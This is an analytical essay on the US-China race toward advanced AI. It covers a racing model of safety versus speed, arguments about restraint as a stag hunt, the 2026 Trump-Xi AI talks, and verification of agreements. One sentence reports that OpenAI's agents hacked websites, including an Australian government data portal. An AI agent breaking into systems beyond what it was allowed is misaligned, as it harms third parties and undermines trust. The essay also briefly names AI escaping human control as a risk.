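"Racing to the Precipice" described complete ignorance, in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, as close to real AI research in 2013, when laboratories knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. By 2026, the United States and China could use benchmarks to estimate each other's position to within a few months, although unreleased models still hid part of it. The contest has therefore moved towards the case in which each side knows the other's capability.

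The AI race also has more than two teams. In the model, with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close rivals, so American companies could feel pressure to cut corners even if China were years behind.

### Which assumptions matter most

These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend above all on how much speed a team gains by giving up safety. Many safety rules take little time to follow. In the model, µ is higher when safety slows teams less. For two teams with enmity of 1 and full knowledge, raising µ from 2 to 4 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%.

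The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins. If the loser could build the same system a few months later, losing would matter less to it, which is equivalent to lower enmity, so near parity could be safe after all. Enmity would also be lower if governments feared a disaster more than a rival's success. A government that thought a disaster four times as bad as a rival's success would have an enmity of 0.25, and with µ at 2 and full knowledge, the risk of disaster would be 12%.

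Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. Its teams know exactly how likely a disaster is, but real developers may underestimate the danger and take more risk than they intend.

Because safety depends on both the gap and enmity, widening the gap in a hostile way could increase the risk. Suppose a leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.5, which gives a risk of 20%. If chip controls widened the gap to 0.6 but raised enmity to 1, the risk would double to 40%. If they widened the gap to 0.6 without raising enmity, the risk would fall to zero. Nobody has measured the gap or the enmity between the United States and China.

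### The case against racing, and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is not in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign to each outcome, then revise them in three steps. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Supporter's view | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
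|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival doesn't | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races, it doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of transformative AI include AI that escapes human control, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that obey their instructions. Solving the technical alignment problem would remove only the first of these. The others also require laws, treaties and public debate, which take time no matter how capable the AI is. Arriving first looks less valuable because a short lead may not bring a decisive advantage. Cooperation would also bring benefits such as joint safety research.

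On the supporter's view, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the last column, a country does best by doing the same as its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each may settle for a hare if he doesn't trust the other. If the numbers are taken literally, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also show restraint is more than one in three.

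The argument is weakest in the third column of the table, where a country that races never does worse than one that refrains, and does better if its rival races. The dangers of racing and the uncertain value of winning therefore do not justify restraint by themselves. The argument also needs the large gain from cooperation, which requires each country to trust the other to comply. It would be stronger if a race could end in something worse than defeat, such as human extinction, because restraint could then be better even against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their table.

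Supporters of racing reply that a slowdown would also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and will need AI's help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Testing a model for dangers is also of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping after a bad result.

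According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead for extra safety work. The racing model supports this plan to some extent, since a leader that is far ahead has room to be careful. But the plan can't help much at near parity, when there is little lead to give up. It also depends on Washington choosing safety once it has the lead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

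A harder objection is that if China is certain to race, most of the danger exists whatever the United States does, and American restraint only makes a Chinese victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but they deny that any country is certain to race and warn that if the United States races, it could persuade Beijing to do the same. Their warning still applies, because by late 2026 there was no good evidence that AGI was Beijing's goal.

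### Mistaken beliefs about the gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped convince American intelligence that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

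During the Cold War, Americans believed they were falling behind the Soviet Union. With AI, they are more likely to believe wrongly that China has caught up. Some did after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when China was still about five months behind in general ability. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also compare the technology industry's warnings about China to past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

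The racing model illustrates the harm of underestimating a lead. If enmity is 1, a leader that knows it is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. If it wrongly believes it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2. It still wins, but the risk rises to 80%.

A leader can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate its lead. In September, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the evidence on released models suggests six to eight months. If a leader believes it is 0.8 ahead when it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a rival that knows the truth can win with a safety level slightly below 0.6. The leader then loses the race, but the risk of disaster is about 40%, half of what it would have been if the leader had known how close its rival was.

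Mistakes about the balance of power can also cause wars, because both sides may expect to win. Small errors matter most when the sides are nearly equal. Secret cyberattacks make such mistakes more likely, since a government could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

### What the two governments said to each other in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he doubted there would be AI talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world.

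In September, Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi repeated at the White House that AI must remain under human control. Trump had written beforehand that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

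The channel could be useful. The websites that OpenAI's agents hacked included an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if American agents got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, Washington would have trouble convincing Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack. But the public accounts of the agreement don't define an incident or name the officials who would answer a call.

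On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to preserve human control. He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting produced a more specific promise, with both sides agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep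 AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

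### Whether a leader or an equal bargains better

Anthropic and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations think the United States can regulate or negotiate better if it has a long lead. The 2026 talks lend this view some support. Chan says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China, and Bessent's remark in May suggests the same. But this only explains why the country that is ahead might be willing to talk, and not why the other would accept a freeze that keeps it behind.

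In nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, the ability to verify compliance mattered at least as much as which country was ahead. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan during the American nuclear monopoly, and signed its first agreement limiting long-range missiles only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. This suggests that rivals reach agreements more easily when they are equally strong, because the same limit restricts both about equally. But in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons, both countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections.

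Compliance would be easier to verify for some AI rules than for others. Frontier models still require huge data centres, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider relatively easy to monitor. Finding out what the chips inside are doing is harder, and inspectors might learn trade secrets. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any American government AGI project work on verification technology, including controls built into chips. A rule against a company using a new model for internal research would be especially hard to check, because a violation might not be visible from outside.

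If the two countries are nearly level, fair terms for a pause are easier to find, but cheating is more dangerous. At the pace of late 2026, a country that secretly kept developing AI for six months while its rival paused could end up with models that handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's can, which would give it a clear lead. If one country were a year ahead, it would still lead after six months of cheating by the follower, so it could accept weaker checks. The follower would still need strong ones, because any cheating by the leader would put it further behind.

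Some cooperation needs no verification. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of keeping AI under control in the same way, since neither country benefits if the other loses control of a superintelligence.

### Equal models, unequal power

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory finish equally good transformative models on the same day. With about seven times as much compute, the United States could search its own networks for flaws much faster than China could search Chinese networks. But an attacker may need to find only one flaw, so the two countries might be almost equally dangerous to each other's networks, even though the United States would be much better at repairing its own.

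Even if the two countries' models were equally capable at first, they might not stay that way, because automated research also needs chips, and the United States has more of them. But China's larger manufacturing base might let it build far more drones from the same designs, and its factories might adopt AI first.

Armies with equally capable AI could also use it differently. An army that lets AI choose targets can act faster than one that waits for an officer to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

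The weaker side may be the most tempted to hand military decisions to AI. Rendall and colleagues think that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to a state that is losing ground, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" launch system as a precedent. A country with an equally good model but fewer chips or weapons might therefore give its AI more authority than its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that faster military decisions leave less time to calm a crisis over a hotline.
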